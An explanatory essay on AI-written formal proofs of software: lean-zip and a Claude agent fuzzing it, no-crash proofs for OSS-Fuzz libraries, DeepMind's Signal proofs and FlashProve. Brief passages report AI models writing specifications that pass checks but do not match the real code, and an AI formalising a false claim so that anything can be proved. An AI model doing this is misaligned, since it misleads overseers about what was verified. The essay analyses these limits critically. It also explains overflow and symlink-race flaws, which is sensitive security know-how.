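Other projects show how to prove more. Senjak wrote a mathematical specification of DEFLATE in Coq (now called Rocq). With such a specification, a developer can prove that D returns the right data for every valid file, whoever made it. Nobody can prove that the specification matches the written standard, so Senjak tested it on a well-known collection of files. Carlsson and Rönning (2022), in *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, set out to prove a similar compressor reversible. They also set out to translate it with CakeML, a verified compiler,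 so that the proof would cover the machine code, whereas lean-zip's theorem covers only the Lean source.

Proofs can also cover files that an attacker has designed. In July 2026, ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) presented an unpacker inspired by lean-zip and written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format. Part of this unpacker moves between numbered states. In each state it reads a few bits from the file, adds their value to that state's base number, and goes to the state with the resulting number. In an example with 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, state 8 has base number 12 and reads two bits. Two bits can hold 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the next state is 12, 13, 14 or 15. If the base number were 13, the file could send the program to state 16, which doesn't exist, and a fast program that didn't check for this would read past the end of its table.

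The program builds this table from numbers in the file, so an attacker can influence it. ImperialViolet's theorem is that whenever the program accepts such numbers, no state in the finished table can lead outside it. Several language models proved this and three related properties in about 20 minutes, after changing some of the code to make the proof easier. Although the result covers one component of an unpacker that is ten times slower than the standard one, this kind of theorem matters against an attacker.

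### The attack

Kiran Gopinathan describes the attack on lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed all theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the bindings that let Lean programs call the original C library, then gave a Claude agent the remaining code and a set of testing tools.

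Claude started 16 fuzzers that together covered compression and five ways of unpacking files. It combined them with tools that report invalid memory access as soon as it happens. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, based on known flaws in zlib.

They found no memory flaw in lean-zip's own Lean code. Claude, which had not seen the theorems, credited Lean's type system. That seems right, because Lean itself protects against stray reads. The clean result is weaker evidence about the round-trip theorem, since Gopinathan does not report comparing lean-zip's output with the C library's.

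The fuzzers did find two flaws elsewhere. Lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads ZIP files, gets the size of the compressed data from the file's header and allocates that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. The header of a 156-byte ZIP file can list a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), which makes lean-zip run out of memory and crash. This is a denial of service, an attack that stops a program from working without taking it over. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. Lean-zip's proofs cover the compression and decompression code, but there were no theorems about the archive parser.

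The more serious flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, with the first 24 for its own records. On a 64-bit computer, whole numbers start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. An attacker can write the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1, into the ZIP header:

> 24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23.

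The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes, less than its own records need, and then allows a read of up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. In practice, the read stops at the end of the file, so the attacker, who wrote the file, can influence how much data spills into neighbouring memory and what it contains. This is a heap buffer overflow (the heap is the memory a program requests while it runs). The arithmetic resembles the unguarded 4 × n in *Broken by Default*, but this sum wraps around even on a 64-bit machine because the attacker controls all 64 bits.

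The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. Version 4.29.1 and an update to the older 4.28 line both fixed it on 14 April (Lean, 2026). The new code checks the arithmetic wherever the runtime reserves memory in this way, so any similar overflow should now cause a crash instead of a write into the wrong memory.

Both attacks on lean-zip worked because the archive parser didn't reject stated sizes larger than the file. Adding that check would have stopped both, although other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime flaw. As with Cloudflare's return address, ordinary use doesn't reveal the omission, because an ordinary ZIP file gives its true size.

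Gopinathan compares the result with the study of C compilers that included CompCert, a verified compiler. By Gopinathan's account, the researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, which rewrite a program to run faster, but did find bugs in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. The pattern is the same as in lean-zip, but the evidence for CompCert is stronger. Its testers looked for wrong results as well as crashes, and they used six years of processor time, against less than 13 days for Gopinathan's fuzzers if each used one processor.

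### Two readings of the result

Readers disagreed about what Gopinathan had shown. In a Hacker News discussion of the article (bumbledraven, 2026), a user called ctmnt objected to the article's title because Gopinathan "found no bugs or errors in the proven code". On this reading, verification worked for the code it covered.

This is correct about the theorem. Nobody produced data that failed to survive the round trip, and both flaws were in places the proofs did not cover. The runtime is part of the trusted base, so its flaw broke an assumption of the proof but did not make the theorem false. A reviewer can also use the proofs to work out which parts to examine next. Those would have included the archive parser, the runtime, and Lean's compiler and kernel. Patrick Hulin found an error in the kernel in July 2026 with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026).

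Gopinathan concludes that verification produced remarkably robust code but the product still had flaws. This is right about what people install, because opening a ZIP file with lean-zip runs the parser, the verified code and the runtime together, and an attacker needs only one of them to fail. Lean's slides from June 2026 nevertheless include the claim that the AI "proved the code correct". This is true of the round trip, but readers could easily think it covers the whole library.

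CC argues that verifying one layer of a system moves attackers to the layer above or below it. Lean-zip has a known weakness of this kind, which its fuzzers would have had little chance of finding. When it unpacks an archive, it creates a folder and then writes files into it. Morrison, writing as kim-em in *lean-zip*, warns that between those two steps, an attacker with access to the same computer could replace the folder with a link to another location, and the files would be written there. Lean's standard library did not offer the operations needed to prevent this.

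Morrison's description also presents lean-zip as a set of bindings for the C libraries zlib and Zstandard, which Morrison tells users to install. Its examples call `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. A developer who copied those examples would apparently have run the old C code, which the theorem does not cover and which Gopinathan had removed before the attack.

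## Proofs that 123 open-source libraries do not crash

The fuzzers ran lean-zip's code more than 100 million times, but their results covered only the files they had tried. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, published a method for turning such tests into proofs about every input up to a certain size. They applied it to 123 existing open-source libraries, packages of ready-made code that other programs use for jobs such as reading images or unpacking files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a response to AI attackers. It argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the usual defences no longer suffice, and that proofs could replace them if they did not take experts years to write.

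### From a fuzz test to a theorem

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than a thousand open-source projects. Each project supplies one or more fuzz tests, which are short programs that pass a string of bytes to some part of the library. A fuzz test for an image library might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data):
    image = decode(data)
    if image exists:
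        assert image.width > 0
        release(image)
```

The `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. A fuzzer reports any value of `data` that causes a crash, a stray memory access or a failed assertion. The developers expect that no value will ever do so, and Anthropic and Theorem used this expectation as their specification. Two news reports, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, describe the method, which comes down to six steps:

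1. Take an existing fuzz test, also called an entry point.
2. Turn its expected outcome into a precise statement: for every allowed input, the program exits normally.
3. Compile the test and the library into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors whose instruction set anyone may use.
4. Have Claude write a proof that this compiled program meets the statement.
5. Have Rocq's kernel, the small core of the proof checker, accept or reject the proof.
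6. If the proof fails because the code is wrong, have Claude repair the code and prove the new version.

A proof can cover inputs of many millions of bytes because it reasons about a loop once instead of running it. Suppose a program adds up the n bytes of its input:

```
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + data[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The invariant is that 0 ≤ i ≤ n whenever the program reaches the `while` line. It holds at the start, when i is 0. If it holds and the program enters the loop, then i < n, so `data[i]` exists and the read is safe. Adding 1 leaves i at no more than n, so the invariant holds again on the next pass. This argument works for an input of any length. The compiled program has no array called `data`, only an address in one of the processor's registers, so Claude has to show that this address always lies between the start and the end of the input.

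A proof can fail even when the program has no bug. Claude may have chosen an invariant that is too weak, such as i ≤ n, which is true but doesn't rule out a negative i, and so doesn't show that the read is safe. To show that the program has a bug, somebody has to find an input that makes it misbehave.

### What the 239 proofs establish

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points. Let P be one of the compiled programs, and let M(P, x) be the result of running it on input x in a mathematical model of the computer. The theorem for each program is then:

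> For all x: if |x| < 64 MB, then M(P, x) = normal exit.

According to EconoTimes, a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Read literally, the term also rules out a program that runs forever, but not one that takes a year to finish. The model M has a fixed amount of memory and imitates Linux. The program is single-threaded (it does one thing at a time) and static (it contains all the library code it needs).

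This theorem covers the files that lean-zip's round-trip theorem left out, since x can be any string of bytes below the limit, including one designed by an attacker. But the theorem doesn't require the program to produce the right output. An image decoder that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy it.

The strength of a no-crash proof therefore depends on the assertions in the fuzz test. If a test compresses its input, unpacks the result and asserts that the two match, then proving that no assertion fails also proves that unpacking the compressed data returns the original input. A proof for a test with no assertions covers only crashes and memory errors.

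Using existing tests avoided much of the usual work. *Cyber Defence*, Metz's New York Times article about companies that verify software with AI, explains that someone must first write formal specifications of how an application should behave. Anthropic and Theorem could use much the same specification for an image decoder and an XML parser, since neither should crash. Programmers had also already written the libraries to do something useful, so there was little danger that a program would meet the specification by doing nothing.

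The same danger arises when Claude repairs the code. If a decoder crashes on a rare type of image, Claude could fix it by correcting the calculation or by rejecting all images of that type. Rocq would accept a proof of either version, so the library's maintainers still have to review the repair and run their ordinary tests to check that the library works as before.

### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

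A proof about C code applies to the compiled program only if the compiler translated the code correctly. Anthropic and Theorem did not have to assume this, because they proved their theorems about the compiler's output. If the compiler had introduced an instruction that could crash the program, the theorem would have been false and Claude could not have proved it. The compiler may still have bugs, but none of them makes these 239 programs crash within the model.

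Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out another advantage of verifying compiled programs. Verifying source code requires a separate mathematical description of each programming language. Compiled programs all use the same processor instructions, so one description covers them all, and it is presumably simpler.

Working with compiled code also keeps language models from writing a formal description that doesn't match the program, which they often do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially returned the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's method. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct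 syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the danger they describe is easy to see. In Anthropic's study, Claude could not leave out an inconvenient part of a library, because the proof was about the compiled program.

zkSecurity, a security firm, describes a project in which Claude writes RISC-V instructions without a compiler and proves them correct in Lean. The project's author took the approach from a 2013 paper and had wanted to try it for years, but writing the proofs by hand was too much work.

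The trusted base of the 239 theorems still includes:

- the model of the RISC-V processor, and the assumption that a real processor behaves like it;
- the model of Linux, including what happens when a program opens a file or asks for memory;
- the translation of each fuzz test's expected outcome into a formal statement;
- Rocq's kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a similar list of things assumed correct in its own RISC-V verification project. The list covers the official formal description of RISC-V, the tools that convert this description for use in Lean, and the theorem statements. Keles calls the trusted part of Anthropic's work "still huge" and says the processor and Linux models need further validation.

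An error in these models could make a proof worthless without making it invalid. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from another study, in which an AI had to formalize the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The claim is false because the correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI wrote a version in which x must be a non-negative whole number. No such x satisfies 3^x = 5, so a proof checker will accept any conclusion, including 51. Similarly, if the assumptions about Linux contradicted each other, Claude could prove that every program runs without crashing.

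The bugs found during the work are some evidence that the assumptions don't contradict each other, because contradictory assumptions would have let the faulty programs pass as well. The model could still contain a subtler error, such as the false assumption that Linux always delivers a whole file in one piece. One way to look for such errors is to run the same programs in the model and on a real Linux machine and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this kind of comparison for any formal model that can be run.

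A proof about machine code must also define memory-safety errors carefully, because a processor doesn't track where an array ends. If a program reads one byte too far, the processor usually returns whatever is stored there and carries on. Fuzzers detect such reads by adding extra checks to the program. Without an equivalent rule, the proof could class a program as safe even though it reads data beyond the end of an array.

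### Bugs that fuzzing had missed

RBC-Ukraine says the work revealed hundreds of bugs, some of which had survived years of testing. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers are very unlikely to try this combination because they mostly use short inputs, often of a few thousand bytes, which run quickly. If a decoder processes 100 MB a second, a fuzzer can test it on a 4,000-byte file up to 25,000 times a second, but on a 64 MB file only once or twice. Fuzzing tools also limit memory. LibFuzzer, one of the tools OSS-Fuzz uses, stops at 2 GB by default.

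Faster fuzzing wouldn't solve the problem, because the number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A proof can cover large inputs with no more work than small ones. Claude has to show that a calculation stays within its limits for every permitted size, so it cannot complete the proof if the calculation goes wrong at the largest sizes.

This flaw needs an input very close to the theorem's 64 MB limit. If it had needed 70 MB, Claude could have proved that the decoder never crashes on inputs under 64 MB, and the flaw would still have been there. A proof can also miss flaws because the model has a fixed amount of memory. When a decoder requests more memory than the model has, the request fails, and a well-written decoder stops and exits normally. On a computer with more memory, the same request could succeed, and the decoder would then run code that the proof did not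 cover.

Another bug was a counter underflow in an unpacking program, which could make the program write outside the memory it should use. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the program keeps a counter of how many bytes of space remain. When the counter is at 10, the program reads an instruction to write 12 bytes and computes 10 − 12. An unsigned 32-bit counter cannot hold a negative number, so the result wraps around to 2³² − 2, or about 4.3 billion. The program then behaves as if it had 4 GB of free space, and whatever it writes next lands outside its memory.

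A fuzzer finds this bug only if it produces a file that reaches the subtraction with r smaller than the number of bytes to write, which may require a long series of valid instructions beforehand. To prove the program safe, Claude has to show that r is always large enough at that point, and the attempt fails if no earlier check guarantees it.

A third bug was an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order in which a program used its file descriptors, the numbers that identify open files in Linux. Fuzz tests usually vary only the bytes they pass to a library, so they may never produce the necessary order. RBC-Ukraine also lists a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular XML parser, and a logic bug that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files. The no-crash theorem could not have exposed the logic bug, because a program can load a forbidden file and then exit normally. Claude presumably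 noticed it while reading the code.

### The cost, and who can check the proofs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and RBC-Ukraine put the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but the average is about 750,000, so a few must be much longer. Keles speaks of a billion lines, but that would mean more than four million per entry point, which is hard to reconcile with the typical length.

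According to Anthropic, the whole project took a few weeks. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because the seL4 team proved that their microkernel does everything its specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing. Still, people could never have written 180 million lines of proof for this purpose. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of the CompCert compiler, whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, and says that the work of writing such long proofs limits how much software people verify.

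Nobody is going to read these proofs either, because it would take one person 90 years at a thousand lines an hour and 2,000 hours a year. By Kleppmann's argument about proof checkers, this doesn't matter as long as the checker is sound. Somebody still needs to read the specifications and the models of the processor and Linux, since Rocq cannot check whether they describe the real world.

Anthropic has made only part of the material public. According to EconoTimes, it released proofs for the programs that needed no changes, specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished parts of the trusted base. The list doesn't include proofs for the programs that Claude had to repair. There may be a good reason for this, since attackers could use a repaired program to find the flaw before users install the fix. But it makes the proofs for code that Claude changed harder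 for outsiders to check than the proofs for code that was already sound.

Anthropic has invited others to verify the results. Rerunning Rocq on the published proofs mostly takes computing time. Reviewers would also have to compile the libraries to confirm that the programs in the proofs came from them, and examine the specifications and models by hand. Until outsiders report having done this, readers have to trust two companies that benefit from the result.

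The bugs are much easier to confirm than the proofs. Keles argues that a person can verify a bug report, because a test only has to show that the program fails on some input. Anyone can run the program on that input. A proof covers all inputs, and a mistake anywhere in its trusted base can undermine it. The evidence that the method finds flaws is therefore stronger, for now, than the evidence from the 239 proofs that no crashes remain.

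The number 239 doesn't show how often the method succeeds, either. Claude could not prove some programs, and OSS-Fuzz contains many more projects than the 123 in the study. If Claude succeeded mainly with small or simple libraries, the method might do much worse on the rest.

### What a program can still do wrong

Anthropic itself stresses that verified software is not free of bugs, and that each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The exclusions are broad:

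| Not covered | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers | An unpacker returns altered data without any error |
| Missing permission checks | A server gives a stranger a private file, then exits normally |
| Leaked secrets | A program writes a password into a file that anyone can read |
| Side channels | A login takes slightly longer when the first letters of a guess are right |
| Several threads | One thread releases a piece of memory while another is still reading it |
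| Other processors | A phone runs a version of the library compiled for ARM |
| Other uses of the library | An application calls a function that no fuzz test calls, or uses a different setting |

Wrong answers are a practical problem in libraries like these. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later experiment that used 21 known logic bugs, including eight from an image library and three from the compression library Zstandard. Such bugs often break rules that nobody has written down.

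The proofs cover only RISC-V machine code, but most phones and personal computers use ARM or Intel-type processors. Their users run different machine code, so they must still trust the compiler. The RISC-V proof is good evidence for other processors too, because most flaws in the C code would affect every processor. But C leaves some behaviour undefined, and a compiler may turn the same faulty line into harmless instructions for one processor and dangerous ones for another. The size of numbers can matter too, as with the multiplication in *Broken by Default* that wraps around in 32 bits but not in 64.

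Even on RISC-V, the theorem applies only to one exact program. A new compiler version or a small change to the library can move instructions and data to different addresses, and each new version needs a new proof. Popular libraries change often, so their maintainers would repeatedly need new proofs.

### Which limits cheaper proofs could remove

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic expects the cost of verifying critical components to fall considerably as models improve and researchers reuse proofs. Reuse would help with updates, because most of a library stays the same between versions. It could also help where many libraries share standard functions, such as those that copy memory.

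Theorem's earlier work offers some support for this expectation. In February 2026, the company reported that AI had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on program verification from Rocq to Lean, with verification, using about two person-days of human effort. By its own estimate, people would have needed 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as much. The saving on ordinary software may be smaller, because textbook exercises are tidier than a real image library.

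As proofs take less work to produce, they should be able to cover larger inputs and more entry points. Other processors would need their own models and a new set of proofs, but the work is largely the same. Code with several threads is harder to prove correct, because the result can depend on the order in which the threads' steps happen. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A proof's invariants must hold in all of them, although the proof doesn't have to list them, and the model must describe how real processors share memory between threads.

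Making proofs easier to produce is not enough to rule out wrong answers and missing permission checks. Tolmach and Klaus say that the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right models. Anthropic and Theorem could start from hundreds of existing fuzz tests because almost every developer agrees that a library should not crash. But someone who understands the product has to decide who may open which file.

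## The Signal protocol and the question of what was proved

The rule "this program never crashes" suits almost any library, but a messaging app also has to keep messages secret, and somebody first has to define what that means. Google DeepMind defined it for Signal, a private messaging app whose encryption protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. On 10 November 2026, DeepMind announced that AI agents in a system called AlphaProof Code had proved key security properties of the code that implements the protocol. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean, and the verification took four weeks. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that DeepMind's researchers describe the work as a proof of concept.

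### From security goals to machine code

The proofs cover libsignal, the library that Signal's app uses for encryption, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. ETV Bharat and Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describe the main steps:

1. Researchers set the scope and prepared agents for separate roles, such as writing specifications, writing proofs and coordinating the others.
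2. Agents described the machine in Lean, including what each Arm instruction does and how Linux runs a program.
3. Researchers and models translated Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million lines showing that the compiled code follows the protocol.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to check.

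Both parts of step 4 are necessary. A program that encrypts messages by moving each letter one place along the alphabet can match its specification perfectly, and anyone can still read the messages. *libshrincs* (2026), which presents a verified C library for digital signatures, makes this point and gives two proofs. The first shows that the C code does what the specification says. The second puts a limit on an attacker's chance of forging a signature under that specification. DeepMind's argument combines two results in the same way:

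> The compiled code follows the protocol. Any program that follows the protocol keeps messages secret under certain conditions. Therefore, the compiled code keeps messages secret under those conditions.

According to Libnanews' *Signal*, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description. The proofs also rely on contracts for the low-level cryptography. A contract states what a function does, and the proof assumes the statement is true, so an error in the function could go unnoticed. Other projects work on these functions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that code for two standard algorithms, SHA-3 and ML-KEM, matches formal versions of the standards. Such proofs could in time replace some of the contracts.

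### Secrecy before and after a theft

One goal of the Signal protocol is to protect messages sent before and after somebody temporarily compromises a phone. Suppose Ana is chatting with Ben when a thief copies the keys from her phone and then loses access to it. The thief has also recorded all the encrypted messages on the network. Signal should keep Ana's old messages secret and, after a short delay, her new ones too.

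It protects the old messages by using a new key for each one. In simplified form, the phone holds a chain key cᵢ and computes

> kᵢ = F(cᵢ) and cᵢ₊₁ = G(cᵢ),

where F and G are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone encrypts message i with kᵢ and then deletes kᵢ and cᵢ. A thief who copies c₅₀ cannot work back to c₄₉, so the first 49 messages stay secret. But the thief can work forward to c₅₁, c₅₂ and every later key in the chain.

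To lock the thief out again, the phones need a secret that was not in Ana's phone at the time of the theft. They get it from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Ana's phone picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, where g is public, and Ben's picks b and sends gᵇ. Both can compute gᵃᵇ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot. The phones start a new chain from this shared value, and they replace their secret numbers as the conversation continues:

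1. The thief copies a from Ana's phone.
2. Ben's phone picks a new number b′ and sends g^b′ with his next message. The shared value is now g^(ab′). The thief knows a and can see g^b′, so the thief can compute this value and read the message.
3. Ana's phone picks a′ and sends g^a′ with her reply. The shared value is now g^(a′b′), and the thief knows neither a′ nor b′.

The thief can therefore read everything up to Ana's first reply to a new message from Ben. If she sends ten messages in a row before he answers, the thief can read all ten. Recovery also depends on the thief only listening during these steps, because a thief who can alter messages could use the stolen keys to pose as Ana and send Ben a different g^a′. A large quantum computer could work out a from gᵃ, so Signal has added a mechanism based on other mathematics and calls the combination the Triple Ratchet.

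Cryptographers usually write such a goal as a game. Braga, in *PQXDH in Lean*, uses games of this kind to define security for the protocol that starts a Signal conversation. In a typical game for the goal above, the attacker controls the network, may copy a phone's memory at chosen moments, and finally picks a message m. A referee flips a coin and hands over either the real key for m or a random one, and the attacker guesses which it is. The theorem then has this form:

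> If m is fresh, then the probability of a correct guess is at most ½ + ε, where ε is negligibly small.

Here "fresh" means that the attacker's copies don't reveal the key, either because Ana's phone had already deleted it or because the phones have since completed step 3 without interference. Most of the difficulty is in defining this word. If the definition excluded every message sent after a theft, the theorem would still be true, but it would not guarantee any recovery.

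### Putting two old bugs back

DeepMind ran a test that can expose some mistakes of this kind. The researchers restored two bugs that Signal had already fixed, working in an isolated copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that the system produced a machine-checked proof that the code was insecure for both faulty versions. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure. *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, in The Indian Express, reports that the system found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

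DeepMind has proved that the current code meets the specification and that the two faulty versions don't, so the specification isn't one that every program satisfies. If "fresh" had excluded every message, for example, no program could have violated the secrecy theorem, and DeepMind couldn't have proved a violation. But the faulty versions test only the goals that their two bugs violate. This test could also miss a contradiction among the contracts for the low-level cryptography, because a contradiction would let Lean accept all three proofs whatever the code did.

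Two bugs are also a very small sample. A specification that rules out a share q of all serious bugs will rule out two chosen at random with probability q², so one that catches only half of all bugs still passes a quarter of the time. DeepMind's bugs weren't chosen at random, because people had already found and understood them. The next attack may break a rule that nobody has thought to write down, as KRACK did.

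*FCP* (2026), which proposes a way to check code written by language models, used a much larger sample of 72 planted bugs. Its ordinary checks caught 71, and a proof attempt caught the last, which appeared only after six calls to the program. If the bugs were a random sample, a specification that catches fewer than about 96% of such bugs would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 72.

Yet the same study contains a mistake that the planted bugs did not reveal. In a task about gift cards, both formalizers misread the requirements in the same way when turning them into formal statements. The models' code satisfied both versions, and the proofs succeeded. A planted bug makes the code depart from what the specification's writers intended, so it can't reveal that they misunderstood the requirements. *FCP* concludes that "proofs strengthen conformance and leave fidelity unchanged".

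### Signal Shot and the other work on Signal

Researchers have studied Signal's design for at least a decade. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi analysed a model of it in 2016. In February 2026, his company, Symbolic Software, released an update to his tool Verifpal, which can now check such a model over three messages against an active attacker. The company's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (2026) says this takes minutes. Such a check can find mistakes in the design but not in the code.

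The verification company Cryspen had worked on the code itself, but only on the core of Signal's new post-quantum component. Its *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that the proofs run again whenever Signal's engineers change the code, and alert them if a change might make the program crash. DeepMind says nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol by any method.

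On 20 April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the non-profit behind Lean launched Signal Shot, a public project with the larger goal of verifying both the protocol and the complete app. Tegmark (2026) divides the work into stages, starting with abstract models of the protocols and the attacker. Later stages verify the code's individual functions and connect them to those models. According to Lean, the project uses Aeneas, which translates Rust programs into Lean. Its proofs therefore depend on that translation and on the Rust compiler. DeepMind avoided both dependencies by working on the compiled code, but had to trust its own description of the processor.

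DeepMind also had a head start on its four weeks of work because the Signal Foundation had already verified smaller parts of the code. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* adds that DeepMind has not disclosed what the work cost.

Chuyue Sun and colleagues give clearer figures for their own tool, which reportedly needed half a day and less than $500 for work that had taken three specialists five months. The comparison is fair only if the tool, like the specialists, had to work out what to prove. If it started from their specifications, the figures cover only the writing of proofs, which may be the easier part. Tom's Hardware quotes DeepMind's paper: "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications".

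### Reading the statements instead of the proofs

Nobody needs to read DeepMind's 6.5 million lines of proof or Claude's 180 million, because Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the theorem as written. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) points out that several independent checkers can examine the same proof, so the result doesn't depend on one checker alone.

Mathematicians already rely on machine-checked proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit behind Lean ran the proof through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But Signal's security goals are much longer and their formal versions are new, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis fits in one sentence,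 and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than 150 years.

Reading a theorem also means reading every definition it uses. A theorem might read `Secret libsignal` while a definition in another file makes every program count as `Secret`. A reader has to follow the definitions down to the individual Arm instructions. In DeepMind's case, that means reading the 26,000 trusted lines, which would take 26 hours at a thousand lines an hour. Careful reading could easily take ten times as long, but a small team could still do it.

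Even then, mistakes are easy to miss. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude took no shortcuts in its proofs, as far as the developers could tell, but that a mistake in the trusted base had weakened a theorem. The developers found most such problems only after building a tool for reading the material. They now recommend writing the trusted base by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

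DeepMind let models help with the specifications. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of its researchers, told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would be taking an exam it had set itself. He considers human review a reasonable compromise. But human review is weaker than Succinct's recommendation, because a reviewer can overlook a missing rule, as Cloudflare's reviewers overlooked a missing check.

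### False confidence and faulty specifications

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on the seL4 proof, warn that verification can create false confidence. A customer who hears that a product is "verified" may not ask what was proved. One response is for developers to publish the conditions next to the result, as Andronick and Klein's company, Proofcraft, does in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, where the claim that seL4 keeps information confidential comes with a link to the assumptions. But many more people will see a headline like ETV Bharat's, which says that DeepMind's system proved that the encryption of Signal and WhatsApp works. The proof is about libsignal and doesn't cover apps that implement the protocol with different code.

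Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, has reported flaws found in software after it had passed verification. His company benefits if people distrust proofs, but lean-zip shows that such cases are real. Defenders of verification can reply, as they did about lean-zip, that flaws the theorem doesn't cover don't make it false.

Kobeissi's findings are harder to answer in this way. On 5 February 2026, his company published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related cryptographic libraries, whose makers advertise formal verification. The makers replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". By their account, the five flaws were in code that the proofs didn't cover. Kobeissi then examined the verified part of libcrux. In Symbolic Software (2026), he says he found three bugs there, two of them in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a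 standard method of agreeing on keys, designed to resist quantum computers.

Whether these two count as bugs in verified code depends on what "verified" means. The proof remains valid, but the cryptography is faulty, so Kobeissi's usage seems closer to what users care about. Anyone can compare the ML-KEM specification with a published standard, but Signal's security goals have no equally precise reference. DeepMind's researchers found that writing specifications against real code was "a stress test for the literature".

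### The paper, the formal protocol and the running program

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators, has a different gap between proof and product. Customers who query a language model over the internet cannot see which model answers, and the provider could use a cheaper one to save money. With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the model's numerical weights without revealing them. A program called the prover then produces a cryptographic proof for each reply, and a second program, the verifier, checks that the committed model generated the reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), the proof is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check.

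The researchers used Lean to prove that the protocol accepts honest replies, rejects false ones and keeps the weights secret. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* explains that FlashProve exists in three versions: the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team doesn't promise that the three versions agree, and somebody has to check by reading the Lean statements by hand. FlashProve has a slow verifier written in Lean and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. The theorem about false replies applies to the slow one. The two verifiers gave the same answer on every test, but this doesn't prove that they always will.

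The prover is not formally verified. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could fail to produce proofs for honest replies or leak information about the weights. The secrecy guarantee therefore depends on ordinary code review. DeepMind dealt with this problem for Signal by proving its theorems about the compiled program.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent follow-up, describes a more basic mismatch. FlashProve's proofs describe a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, but commercial services use floating-point numbers and round them at each step, which can give different results. Song's system checks random samples of the calculation that actually ran. Song also labels each technical claim as checked in Lean, supported by a proof on paper, or assumed.

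With the default settings, Song's security claim allows a provider to replace just under half the words in every reply and still pass. Song says so openly and offers stricter settings at a higher cost. A user has to read the claim itself to notice this limit, because cheating below it doesn't violate the specification and so wouldn't show up in any of the 696 definitions and theorems in the Lean code.

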